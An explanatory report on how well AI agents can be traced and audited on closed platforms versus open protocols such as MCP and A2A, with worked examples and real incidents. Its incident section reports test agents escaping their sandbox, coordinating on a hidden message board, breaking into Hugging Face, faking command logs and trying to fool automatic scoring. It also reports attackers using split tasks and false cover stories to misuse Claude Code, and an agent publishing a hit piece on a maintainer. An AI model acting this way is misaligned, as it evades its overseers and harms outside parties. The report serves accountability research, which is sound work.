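# Whether AI agents are easier to oversee and audit on closed platforms or on open protocols

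## Closed platforms and open protocols for AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools, websites or other agents to carry out tasks, with limited human direction at each step. People use agents to book restaurants, write code, answer email and shop. Some agents run entirely on a closed platform, or walled garden, where one company lets them in, runs them, keeps the logs and can switch them off. Other agents work across many organisations' systems through open protocols, which are published rules for exchanging messages that anyone may adopt without an owner's permission.

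When an AI agent does damage, somebody has to identify the agent, establish what it did, decide who pays and stop it from happening again. On a closed platform, one company holds all the logs, but whether that makes supervision easier than on an open protocol with many unrelated operators depends on who else can see those logs. The comparison is also limited because most real products don't fit either description.

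### From a request to a parcel

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a kettle for under £40 and have it delivered by Friday. The application she types into sends her request to a language model, along with other information it holds about her, such as her address. The model can only produce text, but some of that text is a structured request to use a tool, such as a search of a particular shop for kettles with a maximum price of £40. Ordinary software sends the request to the shop and returns the results to the model, which compares them and outputs the next request. This loop may run a dozen times before the model outputs a request to place the order. A carefully designed application pauses at that point and shows her the kettle and the price. Then the shop takes the order, a bank transfers the money and a warehouse posts the parcel.

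The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator sets up and runs the agent, and the provider is the company that supplies the agent product or the model behind it. With a ready-made assistant, one firm may be both the operator and the provider. A user who installs the agent on her own laptop is also the operator. If the agent buys a kettle for her, the application has a record of the conversation, the shop has the order and the bank has the payment. If twelve kettles arrive, an investigator has to combine these records to find out why.

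### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a model's request for a tool reaches that tool. The application the user talks to is the host. The shop, calendar or database runs a server, which offers a list of tools. The host opens a separate connector, called a client, for each server. To search for the kettle, the client sends a message naming the tool and the search terms. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions from the standard in July, so every message now stands alone and carries the protocol version and the client's name. If a server needs the user's confirmation partway through, it replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with her answer attached. Under the protocol's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host and no server can see into another, so only the host has the full history of the purchase.

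The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The same passage acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so a host can send a correctly formed message without having asked the user.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. In December 2025 it donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*. The Agentic AI Foundation is the Linux Foundation's arm for agent software. Under MCP's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, not companies, and two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any technical decision. Their authority covers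 the text of the standard, but they cannot expel a misbehaving agent because using MCP requires no membership.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the number of actual calls also rose. ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Part of the growth comes from single requests that trigger several calls. For example, a request for help with a meeting may trigger calls to the calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

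Agent2Agent (A2A) applies when the shop has its own agent. The shop publishes an agent card, a structured file that gives the agent's name, abilities, address and authentication method. The buyer's agent reads the card and opens a task, which has an identifier, a state and a history. The two agents exchange messages until the task yields an artifact, here an order confirmation. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, by design, the buyer's side cannot see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. This lets rival firms cooperate without exposing their systems. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, one of A2A's backers, argue in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) that hidden internals make faults harder to diagnose and liability harder to assign, and that serious use will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees.

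Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced that the protocol had moved to that foundation, which also hosts MCP, in August 2026. Before the move, companies held the eight seats on A2A's steering committee, and *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* lists Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and SAP among them. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) adds that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. However, an organisation can back a protocol and still use it very little.

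Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation that houses both protocols grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in about eight months. Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of the companies behind the open protocols also sell agents that they control from end to end.

### Five powers

Closed platforms and open protocols differ in who holds five powers: deciding which agents, shops and users can take part, issuing the identities by which they recognise one another, running the agent or relaying its actions, keeping the records, and removing participants. On a closed platform, one company holds all five. Under an open protocol, each organisation holds them over its own systems, and none holds them over the whole network.

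Current AI agent products range from closed to open. In March 2025, Meta began giving businesses on Facebook and Instagram simple service agents that only users of its own platforms can reach. OpenClaw, at the open end, is an agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that people install on their own machines. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes its core as a "Gateway", a program on the user's device that manages the connections to email, calendar and other services and feeds relevant information to whichever model the user has picked. Huawei is between the two. It uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, with agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat, a Chinese "super-app" that combines messaging, payments and many other services, was one of the first big apps to connect. The entries below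 follow from how each product works, and a contract between the parties could change some of them.

| Case | Admits participants | Issues identities | Runs or carries actions | Keeps records | Removes participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business's service agent on Facebook or Instagram | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Celia passing a task to an app's agent over A2A | Huawei and the app's maker, jointly | Each for its own side | Huawei runs Celia; the app's agent does the task | Each has its own part | Huawei on its phones; the app's maker in its app |
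| ChatGPT using an outside tool over MCP | OpenAI for ChatGPT; the tool's owner for the tool | OpenAI for the ChatGPT account; the tool's owner for the account there | OpenAI runs the agent; the tool's owner executes the call | OpenAI has the conversation; the tool's owner has the calls it received | Either can cut the connection |
| A browser agent on a shop's ordinary website | Nobody in advance; the shop may try to block it | The shop, for the customer's account, which the agent borrows | The agent's software clicks; the shop's site processes the order | The agent's side and the shop, separately | The shop for its own site; the agent's provider for its product |
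| A self-hosted OpenClaw agent | Nobody for the agent; each service for itself | Each service, for the user's account | The user's device, with a model she chooses | The user's device; an outside model provider has what it received | The user; each service and model provider only for itself |

Only the first row has the same name in every cell. Celia and WeChat are closed platforms connected by an open protocol, A2A. Any developer may implement A2A, but nobody can reach the assistant on a Huawei phone without Huawei's permission. This makes Huawei a gatekeeper, a company whose permission others need to reach users or services. Publishing a protocol does not oblige a gatekeeper to grant access. FitzGerald recounts that Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp until the Italian competition authority and the European Commission intervened with interim measures.

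OpenClaw is the difficult case in the table for an investigator. The agent writes its activity logs to the user's own machine in plain, readable files, which the user can edit or delete. This helps privacy, but it also gives a user who is under investigation control of the evidence. Removing a user is no simpler, because someone cut off by a model provider can switch to another model with a one-line command and keep their data and connections. Users also take on more of the security work that a single provider would do in a closed product, including protection against malicious add-ons, which attackers have already used to steal OpenClaw users' data.

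### What is open, and how much

People use "open" to mean several things. An open protocol is a set of rules for messages. Open-source code is a program that anyone may read, change and run. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which its maker has posted for download. Decentralised operation means that many independent parties run the machines. A system can have one of these without the others. ChatGPT uses MCP, but OpenAI keeps the product's code and the weights of its leading models private. OpenClaw's code is open, and a user may run it with Claude, whose weights are secret, or with DeepSeek, whose weights can be downloaded. Two agents from different companies may communicate over A2A while both run in Amazon's cloud, where Amazon could in principle shut both down. These differences matter for oversight because a reviewer can use open code to study how a program works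 in general, but not to find out what a particular copy of it did on a given day.

Most real products combine closed platforms with open protocols. Any compatible agent can use the analytics company PostHog's MCP server once its user has signed in. In one week, PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* put Anthropic's Claude Code at 32% of calls to the server, OpenAI's main entry at 17.6%, the coding tool Cursor at 10% and OpenClaw at 0.2%. Nearly all the traffic came from the products of a few companies, each of which has its own accounts and logs and can suspend users. A self-hosted agent can also depend on one of these companies, since an agent set up to use Claude stops working when Anthropic refuses it service, at least until its owner picks another model.

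### Will the walls hold?

Economists describe the choice between closed and open platforms in terms of market power. In "agentic walled gardens", a few firms give consumers free assistants and restrict whom those assistants may deal with, much as phone makers do through app stores. In an open "web of agents", any consumer's assistant can deal with any business's agent, as any browser can open any website. The owner of a walled garden can filter out fraudulent sellers, rate honest ones and insure customers against an agent's mistakes, but it can also charge heavily for access. An open web could increase competition, but agents would need ways to find one another and to tell real shops from fake ones, and many companies and governments would have to agree on those methods. A walled garden's protections all depend on its owner's power to admit, identify and remove participants, and an open network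 can offer similar protection only if it recreates some of those powers in another form.

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, doubt that platforms can stay closed. They say platforms are closed because connecting two services has always taken expensive custom programming, and because a platform with many users gains by making it hard to leave. They argue that agents weaken both reasons, since agents can translate between data formats cheaply and can read a web page, press its buttons and fill in its forms. If a shop refuses to connect to other companies' software, an agent can still use the website it runs for human customers, and the shop couldn't block every agent without blocking people too.

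The argument is convincing about technical barriers but weaker on other points. Marro and Torr point to terms of service that forbid automation and to countermeasures such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. A shop can also close the customer's account or sue, as Amazon sued Perplexity over its browser agent Comet. Lock-in may also shift to the agent. If most people come to reach shops through one agent, its owner can bargain with the shops as a gatekeeper, a danger Marro and Torr acknowledge.

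Agents that act through a browser may be the hardest to supervise. The shop has not approved the agent, and the two exchange no MCP or A2A messages. Unless the agent identifies itself, the shop's log records its clicks as a customer's. Marro and Torr note that such agents often lack transparent logging on their own side too.

### Four things an overseer might want

"Oversight" covers four separate things, and an arrangement can be good at one and poor at the next.

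- Traceability is the ability to follow an action back to the agent, operator and user behind it.
- Auditability is the property of a system that lets a reviewer establish from trustworthy records what happened and whether it broke a rule.
- Accountability is a state of affairs in which an identified party must answer for a harm, and others can make that party repair it or pay a penalty.
- Regulatory reach is an authority's legal and practical power to obtain information from those behind an agent and to make them change or stop it.

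In the example of the twelve kettles, the shop may trace the order to a particular customer and her agent within minutes. If the agent's log is missing, or she could have rewritten it, nobody can establish whether she asked for one kettle or twelve, so the order is traceable but not auditable. If the log is sound and shows that she asked for one, the order can be audited, but the agent's provider, the model's provider and the shop may each have terms that put the loss on somebody else, leaving no one who must answer for it. Even if the agent's provider has to answer for the loss and refunds her under its contract, its offices and servers may be in a country where her consumer authority can neither demand the records of other customers' orders nor make the firm fix the fault, so the agent could keep making the same mistake.

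The four do not have to come in a fixed order, either. A regulator may be able to make a large platform switch off a feature before anyone has worked out whose agent caused the problem.

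## Tracing an action to the agent, its operator and its user

To trace an agent's action, an investigator starts from its effect, such as a payment, a deleted file or a parcel, and works backwards to an account or a network address. The investigator then looks for the agent instance (the running copy that acted), followed by its software version, the operator who set it up and the instruction the user gave. Each step depends on a record that somebody made, kept and is willing or obliged to hand over.

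Leaving out a step when tracing an action can blame the wrong party. Two instances of one product can behave differently because they have different memories, tools and users. The version also matters because the provider may have changed the software the day before the action. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that network addresses are weak evidence on their own, since they change and several people may share one.

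An investigator can also be certain which agent acted and still not know whom to hold responsible. For example, the records might show which instance placed an order at 14:02 but identify its operator only by a throwaway email address. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Knowing who is responsible isn't always necessary, though. A shop can keep out a faulty agent as long as it recognises the agent the next time it connects.

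### Counterfeit brake pads on one platform

Suppose a driver asks his agent to order genuine brake pads for under £60. The pads that arrive are counterfeit. They crumble under heavy braking, and the car hits a wall. A product-safety investigator wants to know why the agent chose those pads, who sold them and which other cars have them.

In the closed version, one company makes the assistant, runs the marketplace, operates the wallet and ships the goods from its own warehouse. The order number on the box leads to the driver's account, and the account leads to the agent run that placed the order. The log of that run contains the software version, the listings the model compared and the driver's original request. The platform is also the agent's operator, so nobody has to search for the operator separately. The company also has the seller's registration and bank details, and the names of everyone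 else who bought the pads.

The driver can agree to release his own conversation and may be able to download it. For everything else, the investigator needs the platform's agreement or a legal order that binds it. Without an order, the platform may have to keep the seller's and other buyers' information confidential. One request to the platform could produce records of the whole chain. But the platform also recommended the pads and took a commission on them, so it has something to lose by answering fully. And if the seller registered with forged papers, even complete records lead only to an account under a false identity.

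### The same pads over open protocols

In the open version, the driver uses an agent run by a small company, which rents the model from a larger company. The agent uses MCP to search a third party's parts catalogue for brake pads that fit the car. The results include the address of a seller's agent. The driver's agent contacts the seller's agent over A2A and accepts its offer of "genuine" pads. A payment firm then charges the driver's card. Six parties now each hold part of the record.

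| Who holds the record | What it contains | Who must consent or face a legal order |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | Amount, time, both accounts, and the identity documents behind the seller's account | The driver for his own payment; the firm for the seller's details |
| Seller | The order, the delivery address, the messages its agent exchanged, its agent's software version and instructions | The seller, who has every reason to refuse |
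| Parts catalogue | The tool call, the search terms, the results, and the account or access token behind the call | The catalogue's owner |
| Assistant company | The conversation, the agent's steps, and the instance and version that ran | The driver for his conversation; the company for the rest |
| Model provider | The text that went into and came out of the model, if it kept any | The provider, and probably the assistant company as its customer |
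| Driver | His request, his approval and the receipt | The driver |

The driver is easy to find because he reported the crash, but the seller is harder to trace. A2A keeps the seller's agent opaque, so the driver's records show what that agent promised but not whether its operator had told it to lie. The payment firm is probably the best route to the seller, since it has no stake in the dispute and, if banking rules apply to it, had to verify its customer's identity. If the seller wipes its server, the assistant company still has the offer it received.

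The drawback is that the six record holders may be in four countries and use six different reference numbers. If so, the investigator has to match records by time and amount. That may be enough to pair the payment with the order, but it won't reliably identify the agent's search in the catalogue's log if a thousand agents searched for the same pads that afternoon.

### An illustration with invented numbers

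If each record the investigator needs has a 0.95 probability of existing and reaching the investigator, independently of the others, a trace that needs *n* records succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ. For the six holders in the table, this probability is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. For a trace that needs only two records, say the closed platform's order file and its agent log, it is 0.95², or about 0.90.

The independence assumption is wrong, especially for the closed platform, because one company holds both the order file and the agent log. A single deletion policy, break-in or decision by its lawyers can remove both. In the extreme case, the platform's records are always kept or lost together. The chance of a complete trace is then 0.95 however many records it takes, compared with 0.90 if losses were independent, but the chance of having no records is 0.05. Six independent organisations that each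 lose their record with probability 0.05 would all lose them in about one case in 64 million. A closed platform therefore tends to yield a complete trace or nothing, while an open chain tends to yield most of the trace with a gap somewhere.

The organisations in an open chain aren't fully independent either. Several may rent servers from the same cloud company or delete their logs after the same 30 days, and a seller of counterfeits is much more likely than a payment firm to hide or destroy a log. But neighbours in the chain often record the same event. If either the seller's or the payment firm's log of an order is enough, that link survives with probability 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975. Six links with a spare copy each would all survive with probability of about 0.985. The spare copy only helps if the investigator can tell that both logs describe the same order, so both organisations must have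 recorded a matching identifier.

### Identifiers, signatures and delegation records

A persistent identifier is a label that an agent keeps as it moves from one service to the next. With it, the investigator could find the same agent in the catalogue's search log and the seller's order book. Anyone can copy a label, so designers usually combine it with a digital signature. The agent's software keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs each message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message.

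A valid signature shows that someone had the key, but not who. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a key does not guarantee what code is running. An operator could register a well-behaved agent and later run a different one under the same key.

Signatures on A2A's agent cards have a similar limit. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that a signature protects a card from tampering, but the buyer's side still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. A counterfeiter could impersonate a real brake manufacturer by copying its trusted card and changing only the address to which other agents send work. A signature check would expose the altered card if the driver's agent performs the check and has the manufacturer's genuine public key.

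Delegation records show which user an agent is acting for. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, includes a sample record in its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The record lists the issuer, a user (alex@example.com) and the two agents in the chain below that user. It also lists the task's identifier, an expiry time, the one permitted action (restarting a particular payments service) and a fingerprint of the key that the agent must prove it has. The sample is only a sketch, and AGNTCY's own service did not issue such records when the project published the sample in August.

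A record for the driver might permit one order of front brake pads for under £60 before Friday. The seller could use it to prove that a customer had authorised the purchase, and the investigator could use it to check whether the agent had overspent. Neither could use it to tell whether these were the pads the driver wanted. A user's objective is free-form text, as AGNTCY points out, and no receiving service can check a request against it. The driver might have asked for "genuine" pads only in his conversation with the assistant.

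### Identity information in MCP and A2A

Neither protocol requires enough information to complete the chain. The table compares MCP's July 2026 revision with version 1.0 of A2A.

| Information | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the software | Recommended for both sides, unverified | Required on the card of the agent that receives the task; the requesting agent needs no card |
| Agent instance | No required field | No required field |
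| Organisation behind the agent | No required field | Optional on the card |
| User | Outside the message; an access token can lead to an account | Outside the message; depends on the credentials in use |
| Proof of permission | Optional | The receiving agent must check whatever credentials it has declared a need for, but the declaration is optional |
| Signature | None in the basic message | Optional on the card |
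| Identifier that connects related steps | Optional trace fields | A task identifier, if the receiving agent opens a task |

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) only recommends that a client give its name and version with each request, and the client's developer or user can turn this off. *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the protocol's guide for developers, lists the client's identity as "demoted" to a recommendation. The protocol doesn't verify the name, so an agent can claim to be any product, and the specification advises servers not to rely on this information for security decisions.

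The removal of sessions in July also removed the session identifier, which a server could use to group one agent's calls. To connect two calls, an investigator now needs the access token, the optional trace fields or a reference that the server issued.

The access token is the most useful of these. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets one. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server. A browser window opens, the user agrees, and the authorisation server gives the client a token to attach to every later request. The authorisation server can connect that token to a user's account and to a client ID. Under MCP's currently preferred method, the client ID is a web address where the publisher posts the software's details, so it leads at least to whoever controls the domain.

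The Agentic AI Foundation describes the permission a user grants as authority on loan, to which every action traces back. But MCP lets servers skip authorisation, and a tool that runs on the user's machine takes its credentials from that machine instead. MCP also forbids servers to pass on tokens meant for anyone else. This rule limits the damage from a stolen token, but it also interrupts the trace back to the user. If the parts catalogue checks stock in an outside database on the driver's behalf, it needs a separate token for the database. The database's log may then show only the catalogue, not the driver.

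A2A relies on ordinary web security to establish identity. The receiving agent must authenticate each request according to the requirements on its card, but the card's security fields are optional, so a seller's agent can apparently take orders from anonymous callers. Unlike an MCP call, which names the tool, an A2A message has no field for the operation the caller wants. The receiving agent infers it from the text, and an investigator reading the seller's log may have to do the same.

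Ghumare also describes two practical problems. When a request passes from an A2A agent to that agent's MCP tools, each layer logs its part separately. And A2A's developer kits keep tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them unless the operator has attached a database.

### Proposals for attribution

Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of infrastructure to fill these gaps. Identity binding verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. For example, an internet phone call from an agent could carry the identity of the person who controls the agent. The link doesn't have to be public, and it can include others who share responsibility, such as an employer or an insurer. Certification attaches checkable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a human supervises it. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance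 of an agent, with its certificates and bound identities attached.

With such an ID, the seller's agent in the brake-pad case could show that a verified company stood behind it before the driver's agent agreed to anything. After the crash, the investigator could look for the same ID at other shops. Chan and colleagues note that an access token can't do this because it belongs to one service. An ID would also let a service block one faulty instance without cutting off everyone else who uses the product.

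The paper catalogues research directions rather than testing a working system, and it describes several obstacles. IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A service that handles both agents and ordinary programs can't easily require an ID from every caller, because ordinary programs don't have them. People can strip identity data from a message's metadata, and linking every mouse click to an agent is probably infeasible.

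Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to be crucial to the adoption of IDs, partly because platforms have their own reasons to require identification, such as preventing people from using fake accounts for fraud. A platform owner can require an ID for entry, but on an open network each shop must decide whether to turn away customers without one.

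### Shared accounts, copied keys and sub-agents

If ten mechanics at a garage use one agent under one company login, outside records can trace an order for counterfeit brake pads only to the garage. That may be enough for an injured customer, since the garage can be located and is presumably insured. To find out who typed the instruction, an investigator needs the garage's own records. The same problem arises on closed platforms whenever a family shares a tablet, and it is worse with browser agents, which use the customer's login. Separate credentials for each person and each agent would solve much of the problem if people used them.

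A copied key is more dangerous because the trace appears to succeed, with valid signatures that lead to the victim instead of the thief. MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. AGNTCY's sample record is safer because it is tied to a key, so a thief would need both and would have to use them before the record expired. When a key's owner denies an action, the investigator has to look for evidence outside the signature, such as an unfamiliar network address or simultaneous use in two cities. Lin and colleagues propose that the agent also check its operator's biometrics and prove which program it ran, but this wouldn't help if a fraudster persuaded the real owner to approve the order.

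When agents start other agents, the chain from an action back to the user gets longer. The driver's agent might start one sub-agent to find the part number, another to compare prices and a third, which might exist for only 40 seconds, to place the order. If the third uses its parent's credentials, the seller can't tell the two apart. If it gets its own identifier, somebody has to record which agent started it. A harmful task is even harder to trace when an agent splits it into harmless-looking pieces, because each outside service receives only one piece. Chan and colleagues suggest that IDs could link each sub-agent to the agent that created it.

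A delegation record can list every agent in the chain and narrow the permissions at each step, but AGNTCY describes such limits as future work. These limits also depend on every agent's cooperation, because an agent that omits its parent from the record breaks the chain for every agent below it.

A closed platform has its clearest advantage in tracing actions, because it starts all the sub-agents on its own machines and can log which agent started which without anyone else's help. The advantage ends when a sub-agent calls an outside service, unless the platform sends an identifier with the call and the service keeps it.

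### The privacy cost of tracing everyone

Infrastructure that can trace counterfeit brake pads can also trace a clinic booking or a message to a journalist. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas, and they conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. Criminals also have reason to steal logs that list activity by agent ID. A leak could reveal which agents belong to valuable targets and which websites those agents visit often, and an attacker could then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

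The owner of a closed platform can already see most of what its users' agents do, so better tracing there adds little to what the owner knows, though it may add to what the owner can be made to disclose. On an open network, a permanent identifier would give unrelated shops a new way to compare their records on the same customer. An agent could reveal less by proving that a real person is responsible for it, or that its user is over 18, without giving a name. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed selective disclosure for agents, so that an agent need not show its full description to every other agent. A newer draft has since replaced it.

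Chan and colleagues also suggest a trusted intermediary that keeps the real identities and reveals one only when there is good reason, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. An agent could use a different identifier at each shop, and only the intermediary could connect them. The intermediary would need strong security and a reason to be honest, because it would have the same power over identities as the owner of a closed platform. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask the intermediary for a name, and under what conditions.

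## What agent incidents show about traceability

The brake-pad traces were hypothetical, but investigators have also had to trace real agents. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 can be compared by who noticed, how long the trace took, which records it relied on, whether anyone named a responsible person or organisation, and who could stop the activity.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder got into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts raised the alarm. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of days. They had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained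 the intruder's commands, so staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

Hugging Face could tell from the log what the intruder had done but not who was behind it. It recognised the work of an autonomous agent system and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The agents were OpenAI's, and they had escaped from their isolated test environment while the company was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol with a test called ExploitGym. In its public notice of 16 July, Hugging Face had considered two possibilities, both wrong: a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model without any.

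OpenAI had already had several warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and use an internal software store as a message board, where agents left notes for one another.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
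- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the store, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed two days later.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, another alert led back to ExploitGym, and this time OpenAI stopped the tests.

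The trace on 27 June led from an alert to the right test and to the message board the agents used to communicate. It changed nothing, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the board was. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

OpenAI connected its own problem with Hugging Face's on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's software store and the same outside storage account. Hugging Face therefore already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, but the two companies had to talk to establish what it meant.

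Once investigators knew where to look, they could reconstruct the incident in great detail from OpenAI's records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices on records the company supplied. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The researchers could identify the agent that started the board, the one that first posted working Hugging Face credentials, and several that coordinated the others.

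To check their coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent run that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant traffic. Most transcripts still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% the agent had faked the record of at least one command. All the fakes METR found were small experiments.

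The transcripts also contained the agents' written reasoning, which helped establish their motive. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. The motive would have been hard to establish from Hugging Face's own logs.

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its own systems on 13 July, but they carried on elsewhere. On 19 July, some of them gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Only OpenAI could stop the agents altogether, and it needed time to find every copy. It had shut down all known runs of the model family by 23 July, but six days later it found and shut down one more version.

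### A provider tracing its own customers

OpenAI was the operator, the provider and, in effect, the user, so the trace could end at the company. When customers misuse a provider's product, the trace has to continue beyond the provider. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

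The attackers had connected Claude to ordinary security tools through MCP. Their own software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. All the jobs passed through Claude, and Anthropic noticed the sustained activity, but only after the attackers had got into several organisations. Anthropic gave no start date, so readers can't calculate how long detection took.

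Anthropic's records covered only the use of Claude. The attackers' own software directed the campaign and tracked its progress. Anthropic could estimate from the volume and speed of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic could not trace what the attackers did with any other model they may have used.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It named no person, government unit or company, and the first published version of its report did not set out the evidence for the attribution. The label may help Anthropic recognise the group if it returns, but it does not identify anyone a court could summon. The number of such labels has grown. Malpedia, a public library of research on malicious software, has an entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that also lists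 Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, which Malpedia indexes under 37 group codes.

Banning the accounts cut off the attackers' access to Claude, but they kept their software and could connect it to another model. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to some victims' systems on to other teams, and only the victims could revoke that access.

### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

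In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library, through GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the submission because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The post's author was an OpenClaw agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun.

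The attack was easy to find because the agent had posted the link in the same discussion. Finding the operator was much harder. A few days later, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" and asked for help analysing the account's public activity. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it, and Shambaugh published the data. It showed actions at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. Shambaugh took this pattern as good evidence that the agent was working on its own, but the data contained nothing about who had set the agent up.

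The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The operator's explanation appears in the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's next post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator called the agent a social experiment. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

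Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to be the agent's operator to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts, though the person could stay anonymous. The operator published on the agent's blog and shared a personality file that matched one the agent had posted. But Shambaugh considered the operator's story unverifiable because the only activity records available were on GitHub. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had attacked without instructions to do so, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an agent.

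But "zero traceability" may be too strong. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. A court could order GitHub to disclose any email address and network addresses it has for the account, and the model providers to disclose any billing details. The police might therefore have identified the operator even though the public did not. The best evidence about an agent on the open side also came from a closed platform, GitHub.

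The operator could have switched the agent off at any time but let it run for six days after the attack. GitHub could have suspended the account, and each model provider could have refused further requests if it had known which customer was running the agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub activity ended. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, because deletion would have destroyed the public record.

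It was easier to identify who was responsible for a second mistake in the same affair. The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It withdrew the article and issued a statement, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh pointed out that readers knew whom to blame. Both cases involved false text from an AI system, but Ars Technica was a named publication with a reputation to lose.

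### Moltbook and its 17,000 owners

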